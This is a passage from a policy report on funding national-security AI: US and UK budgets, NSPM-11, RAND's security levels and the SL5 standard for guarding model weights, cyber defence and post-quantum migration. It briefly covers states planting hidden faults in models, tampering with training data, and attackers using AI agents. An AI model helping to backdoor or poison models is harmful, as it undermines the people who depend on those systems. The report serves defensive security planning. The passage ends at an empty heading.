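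Some of this reasoning may be secret. Slotkin mentioned a classified briefing on the AI race, and the Pentagon may have based its budget requests on studies it has not released. But the steering committee's work could hardly have shaped those requests, because the budget documents came out in April 2026, the same month as the deadline for forming the committee.

### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI in national security. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Agencies had 90 or 120 days to carry out most of the main orders.

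| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Plan how to give national security agencies enough advanced computing, including secure AI facilities and a test range | September 3 |
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | September 3 |
| Change procurement so that agencies can quickly get the best models from several companies | October 3 |
| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect leading AI technology | October 3 |
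| Write a joint strategy on AI risk and basic security practices | October 3 |
| Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI | None |

The intelligence order covers everything from chips to uses and policies that threaten the United States. The agencies' work under it could answer some of Senator Banks's questions about China, but the order has no deadline or list of questions, so it is hard to tell whether they have done enough.

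Under the security partnerships, agencies may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, attack systems in joint tests and better protect data centres. They are also supposed to help companies stop *distillation*, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a leading model's answers. Much of this work requires skilled staff more than new buildings, so agencies could start before Congress passes a budget.

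For the computing plan, by contrast, President Trump made the secure facilities and the test range "subject to the availability of appropriations". The same condition applies to the whole memorandum, which contains no dollar amounts. The White House budget director is one of the plan's authors, which gives it a better chance of reaching a future budget. But the plan's September deadline came five months after the fiscal 2027 request, so its first funding would come in fiscal 2028 unless Congress adds money sooner or the Pentagon uses funds it already has.

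In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen wants Congress to fund staff, computing and independent evaluation, and to put the main safeguards into law. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own rules. A law would help with both men's concerns, since a later president can replace a memorandum as easily as this president did.

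### Unfilled posts

Funding does not produce oversight without staff to do the work. In 2022 the Pentagon made one of its offices responsible for overseeing the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The figure predates NSPM-11, so the Pentagon may have hired more people since. Still, three people could hardly check how more than a million users work with AI, let alone review AI tasks that grow a hundredfold in length over the next budget cycle.

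The Pentagon's AI chief also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when the deputy placed the post under the research and engineering chief (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters expected it to bring research and use closer together. The size of the fiscal 2027 request suggests that buying AI is still a priority. But an official with a concern about safety or timing now has to persuade one more layer of management before the concern reaches the deputy secretary.

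### Britain's review and its missing plan

British ministers face fewer votes. A government with a majority can expect Parliament to approve its spending, there is no separate authorization act, and ministries get budgets for several years at a time. Most of the argument is between the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury.

The government published its Strategic Defence Review on June 2, 2025, and accepted all 62 recommendations. The reviewers wanted AI and autonomy to spread quickly through the forces. They proposed spending at least 10% of the equipment budget on new technologies and building a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government promised more than £1 billion for the web. The Treasury set the ministry's overall budget on June 11.

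Ministers left the choice between projects to a Defence Investment Plan, which they promised for autumn 2025 but had still not published by the end of January 2026. Press reports that month put the gap between the ministry's plans and its budget at £28 billion over four years.

For a company waiting to build something new, a late plan has much the same effect as an American stopgap, because existing programmes continue and new ones wait. The British delay was harder for outsiders to follow because ministers and officials negotiated in private. It also left less time for the targeting web. A project due in autumn 2027 would have two years if approved in autumn 2025, but only 18 months if approved in spring 2026.

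The American process gives opponents more chances to stop a project, but it leaves a public record of who cut what. In Britain, a prime minister who settles the dispute with the Treasury can move much faster.

### Two earlier drives to fund AI

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to advance AI rapidly, partly because Japan had begun a project to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years and spent roughly $1 billion over ten. To show Congress and the armed services what they would get, it promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

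The planners set dates for each step and assumed that progress in chips, software and vision would come together on time, but it did not. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road near Denver at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. DARPA ended the demonstrations in 1988. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but did not enter service. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that the programme failed to achieve machine intelligence.

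Parts of it succeeded. DARPA's money helped develop better speech recognition and parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The goal for the vehicle was also achievable, but not by the planned date. In 2005 a car from Stanford University won a DARPA race by driving itself 132 miles through the Mojave Desert. Japan's project, the original reason for hurry, ended in the early 1990s without producing the computers Americans had feared.

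DARPA would have gained little by waiting for proof, because the research itself produced the useful results. It would have done better to fund the computers and basic research first, then make funding for each vehicle depend on results. Today's AI is far more capable, so the old failure is weak evidence against it. But tying several uncertain technologies to one deadline is still risky for projects such as large drone swarms.

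The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, proposed much larger targets in March 2021. It wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, and civilian agencies to double their AI research spending every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026.

The government fell far short of these targets. For fiscal 2025, the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI, less than a quarter of the commission's goal. Civilian agencies requested roughly $3 billion, when the doubling would have required $16 billion. The following year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, but that figure included buying drones and other equipment, so it does not show that the Pentagon met the research target a year late.

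American AI advanced quickly anyway because private companies paid for it. AI laboratories raised more than $120 billion in 2025, by Stanley's count. The commission was wrong if it believed that only federal money could keep the United States ahead. Its case was stronger for things that companies have less reason to fund, such as independent testing and trained government staff. A government can easily neglect these even while AI advances, as shown by the seven empty posts at the Pentagon's oversight office.

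### Whether suppliers shape the demand

Critics saw a conflict of interest in the commission, because people whose companies could sell AI to the government were advising it to buy more. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while leading the commission, though it found no sign that this broke ethics rules.

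The concern also applies to current budgets. Companies know what their next models can do before officials do, and they can describe the threat in ways that make their own products seem necessary. Stanley told Congress that cooperation with industry creates "capabilities, and ultimately markets" that neither side would produce alone. A critic could read that as an admission that the Pentagon is helping to create demand.

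Defenders reply that the government has no other source for much of this knowledge. Nguyen points out that national security agencies depend on models they did not design and cannot replicate. An advisory body without people from the leading companies might be more independent, but it would probably know less about what is coming. Officials also ignored most of the commission's figures for research despite its famous members, which suggests that industry's influence has limits.

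The government also has leverage over suppliers on price and control. Under NSPM-11, agencies must buy from several companies, make sure that no supplier can disable a system without the agency's approval, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. These rules do not help officials judge whether they need the product, and the threat of losing contracts could even discourage a company from warning that its model is unsuitable for a military task. Officials therefore still need estimates from people who would not receive the money.

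Legislators can have as much of an interest in funding decisions as suppliers do. At the May hearing, Senator Ernst pressed the Pentagon to keep up its work on biomanufacturing and mentioned a new facility at Iowa State University, in Ernst's home state. The project may well be worth the money, but Ernst is not a neutral judge of it.

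## Funding the protection of AI models and data centres

A state that steals a leading AI model avoids the high cost of developing it and pays only for the spying operation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the starting point for most work on this subject, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's basic design and suitable computers to run it.

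A state that already has good models may prefer sabotage. It could spoil a rival's training run, plant a hidden fault in a model to exploit in wartime, or attack a data centre. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

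### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and estimated which of 38 routes to a model's weights each group could use. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably stop the corresponding group.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of protection |
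|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
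| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Purpose-built facilities and chips, intensively vetted staff |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offered these lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard for certifying companies. The experts agreed much less about what the most capable states can do than about what criminals can do, partly because many state operations never become public. SL5 therefore rests on weaker evidence than the lower levels, and a government could fund it without ever being sure that it had been achieved.

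In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have been starting on SL4 (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, presented this as a personal estimate, and companies have probably improved since.

### The SL5 standard

The task force published the first draft of a standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research. Such a company may gain more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it, so it could withhold the model from customers.

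Under the standard, the company would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in smaller "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed software could run. Nobody could enter the most secure areas alone. Special racks would weaken escaping electromagnetic signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels).

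Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry out two terabytes of model weights in about four and a half hours, but a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take more than six years. The slower connection could still carry about 1,700 words of text a second, which is enough for reports and experimental plans but not for a public service with millions of customers. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that researchers need.

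Thiergart and colleagues left most of the familiar security controls for later versions. The first version covers only what an organisation must plan years ahead: facilities, hardware and the ability to vet and monitor staff. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That is enough time to change passwords and access rules, but too little to put up a shielded building or redesign a chip.

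AI chips are an example of how long such a requirement can take to meet. The standard calls for chips that can prove their identity, reject unauthorised software and keep data hidden from the computer they are attached to. Designers must include these features before *tapeout*, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say only that development takes "years", so the durations below are rough assumptions for a decision made in January 2027.

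| Step | Assumed duration | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers agree on requirements with a chip maker | 6 months | July 2027 |
| The chip maker designs the chip, up to tapeout | 18 months | January 2029 |
| The factory makes samples, engineers fix faults and production begins | 12 months | January 2030 |
| Buyers test a sample of chips, then install the rest | 6 months | July 2030 |

On this schedule, the chips would miss the task force's target by at least half a year. If the chip maker had already fixed its next design, the buyers might have to wait for the one after. If a government waited two years for an appropriation before approaching the chip maker, the chips would arrive in mid-2032. But writing requirements and negotiating cost little, so officials could start both with existing staff.

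Companies might avoid part of this delay by restricting the chips to a small set of programs that someone has checked for leaks. This would require less help from the chip maker but make the companies' work more complicated.

Some other problems may remain unsolved in 2029 however much governments spend. Thiergart and colleagues accept that nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated enemy has tampered with. They also don't know whether long-distance connections between secure sites can withstand attacks by a determined state. If the connections can't, companies may have to move data on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

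### A simpler building for finished models

A model is easier to protect once it has finished training, because the software around it can stay the same. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design for facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended.

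RAND concludes that governments and companies could build such centres today with proven technology. It calls for detailed design and prototypes first, so work could begin now, but a ministry couldn't yet order a finished building. This conclusion is consistent with the task force's longer timetable, because RAND's design doesn't have to accommodate researchers who constantly change the code. The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

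### Gaps in existing standards

Companies have had no established security standard written for AI training centres. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review by Bennett Tomlinson published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, compared widely used security standards with what a company needs when it trains a leading model. It found that the standards work well for ordinary data centres but assume a different kind of system from those used to train leading models.

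Ordinary security systems concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but AI training also moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside it, where operators have few places to inspect traffic. Developers also save *checkpoints*, copies of a partly trained model that let them resume training after a fault. Anyone who copies a checkpoint has a portable version of the model, but existing standards give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints. Operators may also hesitate to stop a training run over a suspected break-in, because every idle hour wastes expensive computing time.

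Tomlinson recommended adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards instead of starting again. Thiergart and colleagues took this approach by building on the US government's main catalogue of security controls. So did the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a draft analysis in July. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers access, computing, storage and system management, and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related project. These omitted areas include many of the items with the longest lead times, so the official work has started with the parts that companies could most easily add later.

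NIST's final guidance could still influence spending. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points out that agencies may write the guidance into contracts, as they have with earlier NIST publications. A company that wanted government business would then have to follow it.

### What SL5 would cost

The most prominent estimate for full-scale Security Level 5 (SL5) data centres is "tens of billions" of dollars. It comes from Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo does not explain there how the figure was calculated or separate the cost of security from that of an ordinary data centre. A large AI data centre costs billions without special protection, so the extra cost of SL5 could be much lower than the estimate. Officials need to know that extra cost to decide whether the protection is worth buying.

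The American Security Project's estimate is far smaller, at an additional $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030. Its only source for the figure is a commercial guide to data-centre prices. It did not set out to estimate the cost of SL5, so the two estimates measure different things, and neither is precise enough for a budget request.

Estimates of how long the work will take are also closer to goals than forecasts. Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. In 2025 Thiergart thought the work had to be finished within one to two years, because human-level AI might arrive that soon. Neither figure is based on a construction schedule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a special effort, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

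Companies could afford even Nevo's figure. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). A $30 billion programme would cost less than 5% of that.

Delay could cost more than shielding or guards. The Carnegie Endowment paper estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million. If the loss is proportional to capacity and length of delay, a security requirement that delayed a one-gigawatt site by six months would cost about $2.5 billion. Designing the protection from the start would avoid much of this cost.

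It is hard to tell how much money governments and companies have committed to protecting AI models and data centres. Companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting their models. President Trump's June memorandum did not specify an amount for secure facilities, and the Pentagon's 2027 request for computing infrastructure covers computing in general, so it can't be counted as funding for SL5.

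Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study, then building small centres that run trained models, and only then moving to full-scale construction. The small centres could be used for government work and could also take in a model whose developer discovers after training that it needs more protection. If a pilot cost 30% more than an ordinary centre of the same size, officials could start from that figure when estimating the cost of a full-scale centre, though security costs might not grow in proportion to size.

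### Who should pay

Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for roughly the first three security levels, since a criminal or a departing employee could take their most valuable product to a competitor. They have less reason to pay for protection against states. If a foreign agency plants a fault for use in a future war, the developer may lose nothing in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security can also fall behind competitors that do not. Nevo notes that Google DeepMind's published plan at the time recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

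AI companies lack some security resources that only a government can provide. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are targeting these companies, and they can test defences with methods that no commercial tester has. They also control encryption devices and protections against tampering that private companies generally can't buy.

According to the American Security Project, no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Companies can interview applicants and search public records, but they cannot see intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues designed a private vetting system with five levels, but doubt that it would be good enough for Security Level 5 (SL5). Nevo suggests the nuclear power industry, where federal rules already govern screening, as a precedent.

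Governments may also have to pay for research that has no obvious buyer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, recommends two new programme managers at DARPA, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. Several companies share responsibility for weaknesses in these areas, so each can leave the others to fix them. Even with research grants, the two programmes would cost far less than a secure data centre.

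Governments and AI companies need to share information with each other. OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better able to judge whether such a link existed. IAPS wants companies to share details of attacks and near misses, which would cost little but might embarrass them.

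The chips and pilot centres fall between the two groups. A government could promise to buy the first secure chips, so that a chip maker would be sure of a customer.

Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach a high security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. An exemption that let a 100-megawatt site open six months sooner could be worth about $250 million to its owner, based on the Carnegie Endowment's figures, and would require no appropriation. The public would still be worse off if the exemptions removed useful rules or other customers had to pay more for electricity.

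Shielded walls and secure enclaves protect secrets but do little against an air attack, and companies cannot be expected to shoot down drones. A government that wants to keep models running in wartime has to pay for air defence or spread the computing across several sites, each of which needs its own protection.

### If rivals are only months behind

Critics of this spending can argue that guarding a model achieves little if anyone will be able to download an equally good one within six months. They are right about some models. RAND's 2024 report excluded openly released models because securing individual copies of them has no value, and the same applies to an old closed model once a downloadable one can do everything it can.

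The argument is much weaker for a model that its developer has not released. If such a model is six months ahead of a rival's best model, and time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI can do) double every 3.6 months, stealing it would roughly triple the rival's time horizon. The rival could also use the stolen model to speed up its own research, which would make the benefit last longer than six months.

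Sabotage is a danger even when a rival's AI is equally or slightly more advanced, because a rival with nothing to gain by copying a model may still want it to fail. Thiergart argues that countries have the strongest reason to sabotage each other when they are close in AI capability and AI is starting to automate research, because a few weeks' disruption could then decide who leads. The claim that a country might never recover from such an attack is speculative, but the danger of sabotage doesn't depend on it.

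| Model | Is protection from theft worthwhile? | Is protection from sabotage worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model used for AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model on public sale | Until a downloadable model catches up | Yes, if important services depend on it |
| Unchanged open-weight model | No | Only for copies in important use |
| Military version of an open-weight model | Yes, for whatever the military added | Yes |

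The last row matters for defence ministries, which may train a public model on secret reports or adapt it to control weapons. Someone who stole the modified model could learn what the armed forces know or how their system fails, so it needs protection even though the original is public.

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival with enough chips and the right techniques could train a similar model of its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give away some valuable techniques in a short conversation. Such knowledge is spread across documents, code and people, which the paper says makes it "far harder to contain". Spending on secure buildings therefore achieves less if the company's staff and research notes remain easy targets.

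### Research speed and government control

Security measures can also make a country lose the AI lead they are meant to protect. Thiergart warned that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose most important engineers are not US citizens. Dividing information into compartments, as secret government programmes do, would slow research too much. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

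The acceptable slowdown in research from added security depends on the size of a company's lead and the chance of theft. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Security that slows research by 10% sets the company back about 1.2 months in a year. If it prevents theft completely, it preserves more of the lead on average when the chance of theft that year is above 20%. If research slows by 30%, the chance has to be above 60%. With a three-month lead, even a 10% slowdown requires a chance above 40%. This calculation leaves out sabotage and the harm a thief could do with the model, which could justify a greater slowdown.

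The task force proposes preparing the parts that take longest now and imposing the full restrictions later. Nevo argues that developing security tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That is probably true of research and vetting rules, but a company that keeps half its chips in an unfinished enclave has already slowed its work. To preserve speed, the standard also allows AI systems to run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the secure network. This would help most if AI were doing much of the research.

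Greater government involvement brings a different risk. Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale centres, with private partners helping to run them as they do at the Energy Department's laboratories. Officials who control the only building secure enough for the best models could decide who uses those models and for what, and could use secrecy to hide failures. RAND's security levels don't address this risk because they mostly concern foreign spies. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

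Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harm of excessive government secrecy, nevertheless argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) for treating high-risk models as state secrets, with government audits and security clearances. Only these models would be covered, and low-risk ones would stay unregulated, so much would depend on who sets the threshold. Arnold suggests a task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials, but two of those groups could benefit from setting it higher or lower.

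The draft SL5 standard would let a company's chief security officer approve the company's own facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether that provides meaningful assurance. A government could inspect the defences and test them by attacking them, without owning the building or holding the model weights. Legislators could also require that independent testers keep their access to a model after it moves into a secure facility, and that officials report each year how many models they have classified.

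## Funding cyber defence and the replacement of cryptography

Most of the computers a government relies on will always be outside shielded AI data centres, and depend on ordinary network security and on encryption to protect what they send. AI already threatens both, so planners can compare some earlier forecasts with what happened.

In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, judged it almost certain that AI would make attacks more frequent and intense by 2027. On November 24, 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure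 worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

The forecast was right, but too vague to base a budget on. It would have been right whether attacks rose by 10% or tenfold, and those outcomes require very different numbers of staff.

The NCSC also judged in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. On British intelligence analysts' scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, which is high enough to plan for. By April 2026 a model had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a practice network, but the NCSC found that the real attacks that autumn were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, defenders mainly need to apply known security practices faster.

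### Finding flaws and fixing them

Much of that work is repairing software. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Defenders also can't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

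The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warned organisations to prepare for a wave of fixes for decades of neglected technical problems. Months later, in October, Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

Few software makers have as many staff as Microsoft to fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as open. But if maintainers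 fixed 200 a month and nobody found any more, the remaining flaws would take about two years to clear.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. AI makes that comparison faster. A ministry that takes a month to test and install updates may therefore be more exposed after a fix comes out than before, so it needs people to install fixes as much as it needs AI to find flaws.

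### What governments have budgeted

By the autumn, the United States had less civilian cyber defence capacity than it had two years earlier. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut about 1,000 posts and $495 million, roughly a sixth of its budget, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and infrastructure owners defend their networks. Officials argued that CISA had strayed from its main job into policing online speech. House appropriators proposed cutting only about $135 million, but nearly a third of the staff had left by the end of that year.

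Some essential repair work costs very little but still lacks secure funding. In April 2025, the US government's contract for the catalogue that gives each software flaw its identifying number came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. Without shared numbers, a software maker, a security company and a ministry would find it much harder to tell whether they were discussing the same flaw.

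The Pentagon has far more money. It asked for about $15 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2026, but that request covers attacking other countries' networks as well as defending its own.

In January 2026, Britain announced more than £210 million for a plan to improve the security of government departments, including a new central cyber unit. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had reported that departments were using at least 228 outdated computer systems, about half of which had no fully funded plan for repair or replacement. It also found that one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

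All these decisions came before the autumn attacks, so they show the two governments' preparations rather than their response. A new Pentagon programme would generally have to wait until the stopgap funding ends.

A legislator can't tell from a budget total for "cyber" how much of it reaches the people who make repairs, since the money could pay for hacking tools, monitoring contracts or technicians. Legislators would learn more by asking how many days each department takes to install an urgent fix and how many of its systems no longer get fixes. If those numbers don't fall after a budget increase, the money is probably going elsewhere. Governments can also pay the people who maintain widely used free software, many of whom are volunteers. Germany has done this since 2022 through its Sovereign Tech Fund.

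### Mosca's inequality

Encrypted messages can be at risk long before anyone breaks the encryption, because a foreign intelligence service can record them today and keep them until it learns how to read them. The NSA (2026) says that adversaries are already doing this.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test for when to act. Let x be how long secrets must stay safe, y how long it takes to move to new encryption, and z how long until someone can break the old. Some secrets will be exposed if

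x + y > z

Suppose secrets must stay safe for 10 years (x), the move to new encryption takes 7 (y), and the old encryption will fail in 12 (z). Then x + y is 17, five more than z. A message sent today is safe because it stops mattering in year 10. A message sent in year 3 must stay secret until year 13, so an enemy could read it for one year while it still mattered. The last message sent with the old encryption, in year 7, would be exposed for five years.

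Everything sent between year 2 and year 7 is therefore exposed for some time. That is five years of traffic, which equals x + y − z. To avoid any exposure, the government would have to finish the move within two years. If the move takes at least seven years, the government would have had to start five years ago.

The table shows how many years of traffic would be exposed if secrets must stay safe for 10 years.

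| Old codes fail in | Move takes 7 years | Move takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0 | 0 |
| 12 years | 5 | 1 |
| 8 years | 9 | 5 |
| 4 years | 13 | 9 |

In the last row, six years of the exposed traffic has already been sent. No amount of government spending can protect any messages an enemy has recorded.

Nobody knows z, so planners have to use probabilities, as in the general decision rule for when to spend, except that the secrecy period counts as extra lead time. If there is a 40% chance that someone will break the codes within 17 years, each year of delay exposes, on average, at least another 0.4 years of traffic. An official who looks only at the chance of a break within the seven years needed to finish the move will wait too long.

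Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, need a different calculation. Someone who learns to forge them next decade can't use the forgeries to read old secrets, so the government often mainly has to replace them before a quantum computer can forge them. The difficult cases are devices that check software updates against a key built into the hardware. If nobody can change that key, the device stays vulnerable until someone replaces it. The NSA warns that these parts may be hard or impossible to update after purchase, and that buying the wrong ones now could mean expensive replacements later.

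### The American migration

Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. Most of it has relied on RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, or on the mathematics of elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

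NSA (2022) had already set out the algorithms that national security systems would need, and a presidential memorandum that year made 2035 the target for federal systems, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an order that brought some of the dates forward (Federal Register, 2026). Two days later, the White House budget office (OMB) issued detailed instructions for civilian agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

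| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | Civilian agencies submit their plans |
| December 19, 2026 | The NSA reports on national security systems, and NIST starts a pilot on its own |
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| December 31, 2027 | NIST finishes its pilot |
| December 31, 2030 | The most important civilian systems use the new methods to agree on keys |
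| December 31, 2031 | The same systems use the new digital signatures |
| 2035 | The last phase of the civilian schedule ends |

Keys come before signatures, which makes sense because recorded messages are at risk already.

The June order moves the deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for high-value and high-impact systems, though Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as moving the federal deadline. The budget office's schedule has five phases and runs to 2035, according to HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. MeriTalk reports that agencies must remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" from all other systems by the end of 2030, but an agency that has done little could still argue that more was not feasible.

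The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimates that replacing cryptography will cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems, which include the networks that matter most to the armed forces. According to MeriTalk, the budget office said the estimate was highly uncertain and expected much of the money to go on replacing technology that can't run the new algorithms. One reason some technology can't run them is that they use larger keys. A common version of NIST's new key standard has a public key of 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for a widely used elliptic-curve method, and some older devices lack the memory or processing power for the change.

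Spread evenly over those years, the estimate comes to about $650 million a year. If agencies had to spend all of it between 2027 and 2030, they would need nearly $1.8 billion a year. The real figure should be between the two because only some systems face the earlier deadlines. Haste can also raise the total, since agencies may have to scrap equipment that was due for routine replacement a few years later. LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025), in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, had already called the 2035 deadline aggressive.

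The June order provided no new money. Like the president's memorandum on national security AI that month, it applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* notes that the work must compete with everything else in agencies' security budgets. Agencies can save some money by buying tools and training together, as the order suggests. But if an agency's plan from October 2026 has to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget, the money will arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, leaving 27 months to meet the first deadline.

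Responsibility for the national strategy has become clearer. In November 2024, GAO found that the strategy was still emerging from documents written over eight years, and recommended that the national cyber director take charge of it. GAO reported that, as of August 2025, the director's office had neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. The June order makes the cyber director and the budget director jointly responsible.

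Most of the visible American progress consists of standards and planning documents. In October, NIST added a roadmap to help organisations turn the standards into plans (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). Ordinary internet traffic has moved much faster, and in Britain about 70% of it already has post-quantum protection, according to Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. That figure is a poor guide to how ready governments are, because a few companies can update browsers and large websites for everyone, while a ministry has to change its own radios, door locks and weapons.

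### The December findings

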